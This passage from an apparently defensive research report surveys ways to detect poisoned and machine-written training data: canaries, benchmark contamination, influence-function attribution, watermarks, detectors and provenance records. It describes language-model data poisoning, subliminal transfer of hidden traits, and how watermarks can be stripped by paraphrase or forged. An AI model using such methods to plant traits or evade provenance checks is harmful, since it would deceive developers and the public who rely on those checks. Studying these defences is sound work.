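Another approach is to plant artificial records, called canaries, in a dataset and check later whether they left a trace. Designers usually make canaries from odd or random text because models memorize such text well. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found in *The Canary's Echo* that such canaries work poorly when a developer releases only synthetic text and keeps the model private.

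Researchers planted canaries in a collection of film-review excerpts, fine-tuned a model on it, and had the model write a new collection. To test for a canary, they counted pairs of adjacent words in the new collection and used the counts to calculate the canary's probability. They then compared this probability with those calculated from collections written by models fine-tuned with and without the canary.

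With access to the model itself, the test identified high-perplexity canaries almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). With only the synthetic reviews, the AUC was 0.62 for these canaries and 0.74 for canaries made from ordinary reviews. As the canaries became more unusual, the test's accuracy approached chance. The model had memorized them, but it rarely produced such strange text when asked for an ordinary film review. Narrow poison seldom reaches a generator's output for much the same reason.

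The researchers therefore designed canaries with an ordinary beginning, which resembles text the model is likely to write anyway, and a surprising end, which is distinctive enough for the model to memorize. At the same overall perplexity, the best of these canaries reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries with no ordinary beginning. The advantage on news articles was smaller and less consistent. A standard canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the original data for the test on synthetic text to work as well as the test on the model.

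An overlap test would have found almost nothing, because the synthetic reviews rarely repeated even four consecutive words of a canary. Similarly, a benchmark maker can mark a test file with a random string to detect direct copies, but the string would probably be missing from new practice questions written by a generator trained on the file.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that exposure can make a benchmark less useful even when no one has reworded its problems. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects that a model must fix by writing code. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three checking each. The original problems and their fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

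OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and because the grading was faulty, according to its post *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct fixes might score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

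The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only solutions that match the details of the original fix, a model that has memorized that fix has an advantage over one that produces a different correct solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks models' results, now labels the benchmark flawed.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for faulty tasks too. Models also became much better at programming during this period, so the rise alone is not a sign of leakage.

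## Can data attribution find harmful documents among near-copies?

In some experiments, attribution methods have found half or more of the harmful documents hidden among machine-written ones, but the defender first needed examples of the harm. Near-copies make the task harder because one effect is spread across many documents. The defender has to score documents in groups, and it is often unclear which ones belong together.

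Data attribution might help because it doesn't depend on a document being unusual. It estimates how much each training document changed a particular behavior of the model. Poisoned documents have to change the model to be useful to an attacker, however ordinary their wording, so in principle they should score highly even when the surrounding text varies little.

### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the document, retraining the model and seeing what changes. This takes at least one training run per document, and random differences between runs can hide the document's effect. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to test the removal of 50 text sequences from a set of only 1,024. In a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effects of single removals showed up only when averaged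 over a very large number of runs.

Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. Let z be a training document, q the output the defender wants to explain, and L the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of z on q as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

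- ∇L(z) is the training gradient, the direction in which the model's weights would start to move if z were no longer there.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. It turns the gradient into an actual shift in the weights, which is larger in directions that the training data barely constrain.
- ∇L(q)ᵀ is the test gradient, which turns the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on q.

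A positive score means that deleting z would make q less likely. The loss on q would rise by about the score divided by N, the number of training documents. Suppose a model has a single weight, a test gradient of 2, a training gradient of 3 and a curvature of 6. The score is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1, so deleting z from a set of 1,000 documents would raise the loss on q by about 0.001.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion rows and columns, so it is too large to compute or invert directly. TRAK (2023) uses random projection to compress each document's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. EK-FAC keeps more of the original structure by approximating each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices. The simplest methods ignore curvature and measure only how closely the training and test gradients align. According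 to *Traceprop* (2026), TRAK and EK-FAC both reload the finished model and pass over the training set again to recompute every gradient, which takes a lot of computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Matching text with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in the training data, then uses BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to rank the documents that contain them. It doesn't use gradients, and an index of the corpus makes it fast even for trillions of tokens. But a match doesn't show that a document caused the output. The model might have produced the same sentence without that document, and a document that did cause the output might share no long phrase with it.

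Rewording defeats this kind of matching, as it does the overlap tests for leaked benchmark questions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method, on a scale where 100 means the true source always ranks first.

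Comparing gradients works better than matching words when related documents are worded differently. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in a set of factual documents to break the overlap in wording, then searched for the documents that supported a model's altered beliefs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, BM25, a word-matching method, retrieved 31% of them in its top 50 results, while a gradient comparison retrieved 63%. Comparing the model's internal representations worked equally well and took less compute.

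### How near-copies dilute influence

Suppose 50 near-copies of a harmful document together move a model's output by 2.0 units. Each copy's equal share is 0.04 units, so deleting any one barely changes the output. A harmless but unique document with an effect of 0.1 units would rank above all 50.

The leave-one-out effect is usually smaller than the equal share, because later copies add less than earlier ones. Suppose the combined effect of k copies is 2.2k / (k + 5), which gives 2.0 for 50 copies. Deleting one copy lowers the effect by about 0.004, to 1.996. The 50 leave-one-out effects add up to 0.19, less than a tenth of the effect of deleting the whole group.

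Such small effects are also hard to check. If the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 across training runs, detecting a change of 0.04 at two standard errors takes about 50 runs with the document and 50 without it. Detecting a change of 0.004 takes about 5,000 of each.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this dilution in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They trained 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For 100 of the questions, the records included five versions of the answer that differed by a token or two. Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.41, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies about five times as closely as the unique ones, so a low influence score did not mean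 that the model had learned little from the text. A typical run included only about two of the other four versions, and dozens of copies would probably dilute the score much further.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that deleting a document removes only the information unique to it, while anything it shares with other documents stays in the training set. In a machine-written corpus with repeated openings, layouts and phrases, documents may have less unique information to remove.

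### Scoring groups

A defender can avoid dilution by estimating the effect of deleting all the near-copies at once. The usual method adds up their individual influence scores, which misses the way they overlap. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the overlap. If f is the quantity of interest, H_f its curvature and u the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z) over the group, the estimated effect of deleting the group is

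(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u.

For k identical copies, the first term grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k². In six tests on small models, this estimate tracked actual retraining better than the plain sum did. The plain sum underestimates the effect of deleting near-copies and overestimates the effect of adding them. In the example above, the first copy alone moves the output by 0.37, which would wrongly suggest a total of 18 for 50 copies.

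Deciding which documents belong together is the harder problem, as it is for other tests that judge documents in groups. Suppose a generator has written a million pages from one template, and 50 of them contain the same poison in different words. Grouping the pages by template captures the whole harmful effect, but only one page in 20,000 in that group is harmful. Grouping by exact wording may put each of the 50 paraphrases in its own group. Grouping by subject works only if the poison is confined to a narrow subject.

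Influence scores can help identify likely groups of near-copies. In the experiment by Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, the most influential record for a unique target had about nine times the influence of the second most influential. For targets with near-copies, the ratio was only 1.3. Such a low ratio is a clear sign of duplication, but measuring it required the 1,000 trained models.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted a large pretraining corpus into bins and added up the influence scores in each. They then made a model unlearn selected bins and compared the result with unlearning random text on the same topics. That comparison would be useful for poison too, since it helps separate the effect of a bin from the effect of its topic. But the study traced social reasoning, a skill that probably draws on far more text than a typical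 attack would.

### Experiments with harmful data

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 unsafe conversations among about 41,700 safe ones, nearly all from the machine-written collection UltraChat. Tracing the model's unsafe answers back to training data worked poorly, because most of the words in a long answer are harmless. The researchers instead used a classifier and human reviewers to pick out a small set of unsafe training examples, then searched for documents with gradients similar to those examples.

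Of the 100 documents that attribution ranked highest, 51 were unsafe. Wildguard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, found 46. In a second test with more explicit harm, attribution found 57 and Wildguard found 59. The known examples came from the training set, so if the counts include them, attribution found fewer than 51 and 57 new unsafe documents.

Removing the 100 documents helped much more in the second test, where attribution had found most of the poison. After retraining, the model complied with one of 20 unsafe requests, down from ten. In the first test, it complied with 26 of 30, down from 28, while a model trained only on the clean conversations complied with 20 of 30.

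Pan and colleagues also hid 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 biographies collected from the web. Attribution ranked 61 of them in its top 100. The clean biographies were probably human-written, and the detection rate was no higher than with UltraChat. However, the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 UltraChat conversations. Training on the mixture made a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then tested filtering methods by deleting the 6,000 documents each method ranked highest. The attribution method EK-FAC caught 71% of the bad advice, while a language model that read the documents caught 97%. The trained model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 12.2% after filtering with EK-FAC, not much below the 13.9% after random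 deletion. Filtering with the language model reduced it to zero.

| Source | Method | Harmful share of the data | Harmful documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, first test | Gradient similarity | 0.2% | 53% | 0.1% |
| Pan and colleagues, explicit harm | Gradient similarity | 0.2% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Pan and colleagues, biographies | Gradient similarity | 1.5% | 41% | 0.4% |
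| Rosser and Lee | EK-FAC | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| Rosser and Lee | Language-model judge | 50% | 97% | 3% |

None of these experiments varied the number of near-copies, but Jiao and colleagues tested something close to it. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 UltraChat conversations, then added safe examples that looked similar, such as refusals of harmful requests. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average precision of LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 (1 is perfect), while Wildguard's barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals as unsafe. How well attribution works can therefore also depend on how closely clean text resembles the poison, even though attribution measures effects on the model.

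Attribution is even less reliable when a whole synthetic dataset carries a trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested it on number sequences written by models with a favorite animal. In one model that preferred dogs, the 30% of sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to transfer the full preference. The ranking was less accurate for elephants, and in another model it was close to useless for most animals. Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences, probably because a few tokens scattered across many sequences carry most of the signal.

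### Attributing behavior to clusters

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, traced behavior to clusters of data. They studied preference data, which is pairs of answers with the better one labeled. The dataset has 260,000 pairs, according to *predictive data debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more recognizable features, and grouped features that tend to occur together. They looked for groups that were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen them.

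Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (R² = 0.9). They explained 58% for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of those prompt clusters made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also revealed that training on the dataset made models comply with some unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed this. Near-copies should strengthen a cluster's signal instead of diluting it, because the method doesn't depend on any single document having a measurable effect.

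Finding a cluster did not always let the researchers remove the behavior. They tried to suppress four prompt-specific behaviors, and only one, inventing web links to sensitive resources, declined by a statistically significant amount. When they filtered out examples of questionable fan fiction, the model still learned some of the behavior. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage.

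Rosser and Lee ran into the same problem in a shortened version of the fine-tuning for Olmo 3. For most of the behaviors they studied, deleting the top-ranked 10% or 25% of documents worked no better than random deletion. Only about 0.2% of the documents told users that their feelings were valid, yet deleting 10% of the data did not reduce the model's habit of saying this. Training on programming problems alone produced many of the same behaviors. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of them and that fine-tuning only brought them out. The main exception was refusals, which filtering did reduce.

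### How accurate the estimates need to be

Critics object that influence functions are unreliable for large neural networks. The formula is valid only at a true minimum of the training loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. They also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

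To test the influence estimates, the researchers trained pairs of small models with and without the texts that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which texts had taught it. The texts with the highest estimated influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. A defender who reads the highest-ranked documents may therefore find harmless documents related to the poisoned ones.

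Ranking groups may require less accuracy. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual effects for groups making up 0.25% to 25% of a training set. The predictions were often far too small, yet they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 means identical order). Random errors in individual scores also tend to cancel when the scores are added. But the study used simple linear classifiers, and the researchers constructed cases in which the pattern fails.

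Near-copies could cause data attribution to rank groups of documents in the wrong order. The 50 copies in the earlier example have a summed score of 0.19 and a true effect of 2.0. A group of 50 unrelated documents with a true effect of 0.5 would have a summed score near 0.5, so it would rank above the poisoned copies. The ranking is reliable only if the groups contain similar amounts of repetition, which may not be true of machine-written and human-written groups. Errors also cancel less among near-copies, because their gradients are almost the same.

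### Removing duplicates first

Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents before training, makes influence easier to measure. If it reduces the 50 copies to one, the poison's effect falls from 2.0 to 0.37, and deleting the last copy removes the remaining 0.37. The leave-one-out effect is then about 100 times as large as it was with 50 copies.

Paraphrases weaken this benefit. If ten reworded versions survive, their combined effect is still 1.47, but deleting one changes the output by only 0.05. Some deduplication methods miss even simple variations. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) examined a version of the web dataset C4 after approximate deduplication had removed about 3% of the documents. The remaining data still contained placeholder pages identical except for a person's name.

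A looser standard for duplicates would catch more paraphrases but also delete ordinary machine-written pages that share a template. The defender could instead keep such pages and score them as a group.

### Attributing a behavior to a generator

When the generator itself has an unwanted trait, the useful question is which generator caused the behavior. Answering it requires knowing which model wrote each document, and ideally the version and the prompt. Developers can record this for fine-tuning data they generate themselves, but it is usually missing for text from the open web.

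The developer also needs something to compare the text with. Deleting everything a generator wrote could remove 40% of a training set, and the model would change in many ways unrelated to the trait. A fairer test replaces the text with another generator's versions of the same source pages, which keeps the subjects and the amount of data roughly constant. The strongest method in the study by Weckbecker and colleagues used a similar comparison, looking for tokens on which the biased teacher differed from teachers with other preferences. A defender may not have access to those other teachers.

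Testing generators takes far fewer training runs than testing documents. With ten generators, a developer could train small models on the full mix and on ten versions that each replace one generator's text. Repeating each five times would take 55 runs in total. The results would apply to a large model only if the trait also appears in small ones. Several generators might share the trait, for example because they descend from the same base model. Replacing one at a time would then change little, for the same reason that deleting one of 50 near-copies changes little.

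## What can watermarks and provenance records add?

Watermarks and provenance records can show which generator wrote a document, or that a page existed before generators were common, but not whether the text is harmful. When most text is machine-written, a watermark marks the normal case, so it does little to identify poisoned documents. Watermarks are more useful for sorting a corpus, since a developer could use them to rebuild a human baseline, compare generators, or trace an unwanted trait to its source.

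### Green-list watermarks

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one of the most widely studied schemes. A generator that uses it takes these steps for each new token:

1. Compute the usual probability of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Put the previous token through a hash function, often together with a secret key. The result looks random but is always the same for the same token and key.
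3. Use the result to assign a share γ of the vocabulary to a green list and the rest to a red list.
4. Add a constant δ to the log-probability of each green token and rescale, which makes green tokens more likely.
5. Choose the next token using the adjusted probabilities.

The lists change from token to token, so no word is always green. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, setting δ to 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. If a red word starts with a probability of 99.9%, the same setting still leaves it above 99%. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several words are plausible.

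Anyone who has the hash function and the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the generator. Text written without the rule should contain about γT green tokens out of T. If it contains g, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5, and 130 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. In a billion human documents, that would produce about 30,000 false alarms, while an outlier test that flags 1% would produce 10 million. Repeated phrases can push human text over the threshold, so the detector should count each one only once.

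In tests with 200-token passages and δ = 2, about 160 tokens were green on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the marked passages. Most of the misses were predictable text, such as passages the model had memorized and sports reports with a fixed format. Datasets built from rigid templates may be hard to mark for the same reason.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). In a three-round version, the generator draws eight candidate tokens using its ordinary probabilities, so the same token may appear more than once. A key and the preceding few tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1 in each round. The higher-scoring candidate in each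 pair advances, with ties broken at random, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token.

The detector recomputes these scores and averages them over the whole text. When two different tokens compete in a round, the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a token in unmarked text. If both candidates are the same token, the round adds no evidence. The researchers usually used 30 rounds, which gives the detector more evidence per token.

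When each match has two candidates, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random scores. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, and users' approval and disapproval rates differed by no more than 0.02%. However, the deployed version somewhat reduces the variety among responses, which could make a machine-written baseline slightly narrower.

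Claude uses a version of the same scheme, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

### Marking duties

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark text, image, audio and video output in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the EU market until December 2 to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), and that transition period has now ended.

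About 190 organizations have signed a code of practice on how to comply, according to Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because marking can reduce the quality of very short texts.

The duty to tell readers about AI use is narrower. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A web page may therefore carry a hidden watermark but no visible label.

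Few people can check for the watermarks yet. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on December 2 that large technology companies were still struggling to let the public check text. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and is open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own Claude output. An AI developer that wants to screen a web crawl does not clearly qualify. The developer would also need access to every other provider's detector, since each provider has its own key.

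The watermarks are also less reliable on six older Claude models when a user changes the settings that control how random the output is. Developers may well change those settings to get more varied training data.

### Sorting a corpus by origin

Even perfect watermark detection would barely narrow the search for poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker uses a watermarked generator to write 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion. If 24% of the corpus is machine-written and all of that text is marked, the defender still has 240 million documents to search, or 800 million if the share is 80%. If the attacker uses an unmarked model instead, a search of the marked documents will miss all 250.

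Watermarks are more helpful for removing machine-written text from a baseline. In the earlier invented example, a perplexity filter flagged 5% of human documents when 80% of its baseline was machine-written. If watermarks let the developer remove nine in ten of those machine-written documents, their share would fall to 29%, and the filter would flag only 1.4% of human documents. But it would also catch only 66% of crude poison, down from 87%, and still almost no fluent poison.

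Removing watermarked text can also remove human work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person could carry the watermark if Claude cleaned it up or translated it. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for detection, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A human baseline built by removing watermarked text would therefore lose many translations of human writing.

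Watermarks could also help a defender who wants to pool documents but doesn't know which ones belong together. If each generator has its own watermark key, the defender can group web text by generator and compare the groups. A similar comparison of the word filter's discard rates revealed the biased teacher in the experiments by Dang and colleagues.

The same grouping would let a developer look for the source of a trait by replacing one generator's text at a time. But it would not isolate a single attacker's output. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing that identifies a user, so one customer's poisoned documents would be grouped with everything else Claude wrote.

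### Missing, lost and forged marks

Watermarking works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Dathathri and colleagues note that cooperation is hard to enforce for openly available models, which people can download and run themselves. Such models also write training data; Niklaus and colleagues used several small open ones in their rephrasing experiments.

Editing weakens a mark, but short edits rarely remove it from a long text. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and 80% are green in marked text, about the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues observed. If a fraction f of the tokens keep the mark after editing, the expected score is roughly

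z = 0.6 × f × √T.

With 200 tokens, the score is about 8.5 for the original text and 2.1 if only a quarter of the tokens keep the mark. Reaching the threshold of 4 would then take about 700 tokens, or about 4,400 if only a tenth keep the mark.

A thorough paraphrase can remove a watermark altogether. When a generator rephrases a web page that another model wrote, it replaces most of the first model's word choices and adds its own watermark, if it has one. The new watermark identifies only the model that rephrased the page, so the page's earlier history is lost unless somebody recorded it.

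Watermarks can also be forged. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model can learn to write text that carries another model's watermark, and warned that someone could use this to damage a company's reputation. A forged watermark could also lead a developer to blame the wrong generator for a trait or discard a good source.

### Traces in trained models

Watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in a model trained on it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. They then mixed these in different proportions with unmarked text from the same model and fine-tuned a Llama 1 model of the same size on each mixture.

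The watermark signal left in the fine-tuned model's output was too weak for the ordinary test to work well. Instead, the researchers gave the model hundreds of thousands of tokens of watermarked text and checked whether its next-token predictions favored green tokens. When they could not see the model's probabilities, they prompted it for new text and scored only tokens that followed word sequences common in the watermarked data.

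The table shows a p-value for each kind of access. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on watermarked text.

| Access to the model | Original watermarked texts available | Watermarked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Full | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
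| Answers only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The test has to count each token sequence only once and ignore sequences copied from the prompt. Without these precautions, the answers-only test produced p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on watermarked text.

One choice that weakens the trace is hashing more than one preceding token, because longer windows leave fewer repeated patterns for the model to learn. In one experiment where all of the training text was marked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. SynthID-Text's published experiments used a window of four, so its traces may also be weak, although it uses a different method, tournament sampling.

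Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The trace was stronger when the researchers trained all of the model's weights than when they used a form of low-rank adaptation. Nief and colleagues found the opposite pattern for subliminal learning, so a strong watermark trace does not imply that the model has also picked up a hidden trait.

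When a model is trained on another model's watermarked text, its output sometimes carries the watermark too. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that a typical watermark score fell from about 20 in the original text to about 6 in text from a model trained on it, still above the detection threshold of 4. A defender who sorts documents by watermark could therefore attribute some of the second model's text to the first.

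Watermark traces in a model can show that it learned from a particular generator, which is useful when the training records are missing, but they do not show that the generator caused a particular behavior. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, so the effect of watermarked text spread through a large pretraining corpus is less certain.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for features that machine-written text tends to have. Binoculars compares how unpredictable a text is to one language model with how unpredictable another model's predictions are to the first. This makes it less likely to flag human text as machine-written just because its subject is predictable. Pangram's detectors are language models trained on labeled examples of human and machine-written text.

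Visokay and colleagues tested Binoculars and two Pangram detectors, one open and one commercial. The table gives approximate results on benchmark texts, along with false alarms on web pages from before 2022.

| Detector | English machine-written text caught | Other languages | Pre-2022 pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 73% | 15% | about 3% of English pages |
| Open Pangram | 72% | 36% | 4.5% of English-only pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages |
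| Pangram 4 (commercial) | about 87% | 71% | 2 of 20,100 pages |

Two of these figures are calculated from other results in the paper. The 3% for Binoculars comes from the number of pages that it and open Pangram would both flag by chance, and the 87% for Pangram 4 comes from how often it missed the same texts as the open model. Many of the benchmark texts came from generators from about 2023, so detection rates may differ for text from current generators.

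The researchers set the open detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of human benchmark text, so the higher rates on real web pages show that a threshold can transfer poorly. The open Pangram detector's false alarms also clustered on particular websites, probably because of page templates, so a developer who deleted every flagged page could lose most of a human-written site.

On English-only pages, open Pangram could still remove much of the machine-written text from a baseline. If 24% of the pages were machine-written, removing everything it flagged would reduce that share to about 8%, but would also remove 4.5% of the human pages. But if 80% were machine-written, the remaining pages would still be about 54% machine-written. The commercial detector is more accurate, but its developer charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could afford to run it on only a sample.

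Pew Research Center also compared the open detector with a commercial version, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages. Their overall estimates were similar, and they agreed on 96% of pages but disagreed on about 2,500. Because most pages were human-written, much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61.

Some detectors do much worse on formal writing. Creanga and Dinu tested one that labeled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. A threshold strict enough to remove these false alarms also reduced detection of machine-written text to 1.2%. They got an AUC of 0.217 for Binoculars, far worse than guessing. An AUC that low could mean they read the score backwards, in which case the AUC would be 0.783.

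Paraphrasing weakens some of these detectors less than it weakens watermarks. Creanga and Dinu's detector still caught 95% of machine-written samples after another model had rewritten them three times to sound more human. Rewriting can remove a watermark without making the text more like human writing, so a developer has reason to use both watermarks and detectors.

### Detectors and model collapse

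A detector can limit model collapse even when it makes mistakes. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained two small models on a mixture of Wikipedia text and model output, had them generate more text, and repeated the process for nine generations. They trained a detector and used its estimates, rather than labels of which text was human, to decide how often to include each document in training.

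If q is the detector's estimate that a document is machine-written, the document's weight is proportional to

(1 − q)^b,

where b is a constant of at least 1 that corrects the detector's tendency to label human text as machine-written. With b = 1, a document with q = 0.1 has nine times the weight of one with q = 0.9. The procedure draws documents at random according to these weights, and each can appear up to ten times.

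The weighting lowered the final models' perplexity on human text by 1.5% to 26% compared with training on the whole mixture. The distribution of perplexity in the models' own output changed very little over the generations, whereas without the weighting it became narrower or wider depending on the decoding method. A stable distribution would help an outlier test because the test's threshold would need less adjustment.

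When half of the pool was human-written, weighting even worked better than a perfect filter that kept only the human text, so some machine-written text was evidently useful. But the models had at most 360 million parameters, the study covered only fine-tuning, and at least a third of the pool was human-written in every test. Drayson and colleagues also did not use poisoned data. If the detector mistook a poisoned document for human writing, the procedure might include it several times.

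### Old archives and fixed copies

Text archived before 2022 is the simplest human baseline. The commercial Pangram detector flagged almost nothing in its sample of crawls from 2019 to 2021, so they probably contained very little machine-written text. The archive's date is better evidence of a text's age than the date printed on the page, because the website's owner can change the page later.

However, old archives contain no recent events, products or slang, so a filter that uses one as its baseline may treat new names as suspicious. Old text may also be poisoned, since people could publish poison before 2022 too. An old archive is therefore more useful for measuring how a new crawl has changed than for replacing the crawl completely.

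A developer also needs to know that an archived copy matches what the dataset's makers checked. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents later. Carlini and colleagues warned in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can change the content at an address after the dataset's makers have checked it.

A dataset's makers can guard against this by publishing a hash, or short fingerprint, of every item. The developer then computes the hash of each download and rejects any that don't match. Web pages often change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, so a strict check also rejects good pages. Storing and distributing the text itself avoids that loss. Either way, a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed since the makers collected it, so any poison already in it will pass.

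### Signatures and generation records

A digital signature can show who issued a file. Claude attaches a signed record to supported image files using C2PA, an open standard that some cameras and photo editors also use. The record is stored alongside the image data, so it can disappear when somebody converts the file or takes a screenshot. A signature on a web article would likewise be lost if a crawler kept only the text. A signature that survived could confirm that a trusted publisher issued the article, but not that the article was correct.

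The most complete records come from developers who generate their own training data. For each document, they can record the generator, its version, the prompt, the source page and the date. At 200 bytes per record, a billion documents would need 200 gigabytes, which is small compared with the text itself. Unlike a watermark, these records still identify the source page after the text is rephrased, and they can show which documents came from the same prompt or template.

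Records also make watermark traces easier to find, because the most sensitive tests by Sander and colleagues relied on the original watermarked texts.

Keeping records of everything a company's public chatbot writes is harder. In principle, other developers could check web pages against such records. But Dathathri and colleagues note that this would require companies to coordinate and to store all users' interactions, which raises privacy concerns.

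### The cost of trusted sources

A developer who has no record of a document's origin might accept text only from well-known websites, which would exclude most human writing. In the August 2026 crawl, the most central sites that Visokay and colleagues studied held 2.7% of the pages. Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of those pages, compared with 24% of all pages, so the sites held about 3% of all human-written pages.

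A broader list that included universities, national newspapers, governments and established companies would cover about 29% of pages. It would still leave out roughly two thirds of human-written pages, which are on less central sites, such as those of small businesses, local organizations and individuals.

Central sites are not always safe either. Some, such as Wikimedia's, publish text written by the public, so a developer who trusts the whole site also trusts many unknown contributors.

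## Which repairs have been tested?

Several repairs work well where researchers have tested them, but few of those tests used anything like a large, mostly machine-written text corpus. Some repairs keep the outlier test and change its score or its baseline. Others drop it and instead check the content of documents, rewrite them, limit how much each source contributes, or audit the trained model.

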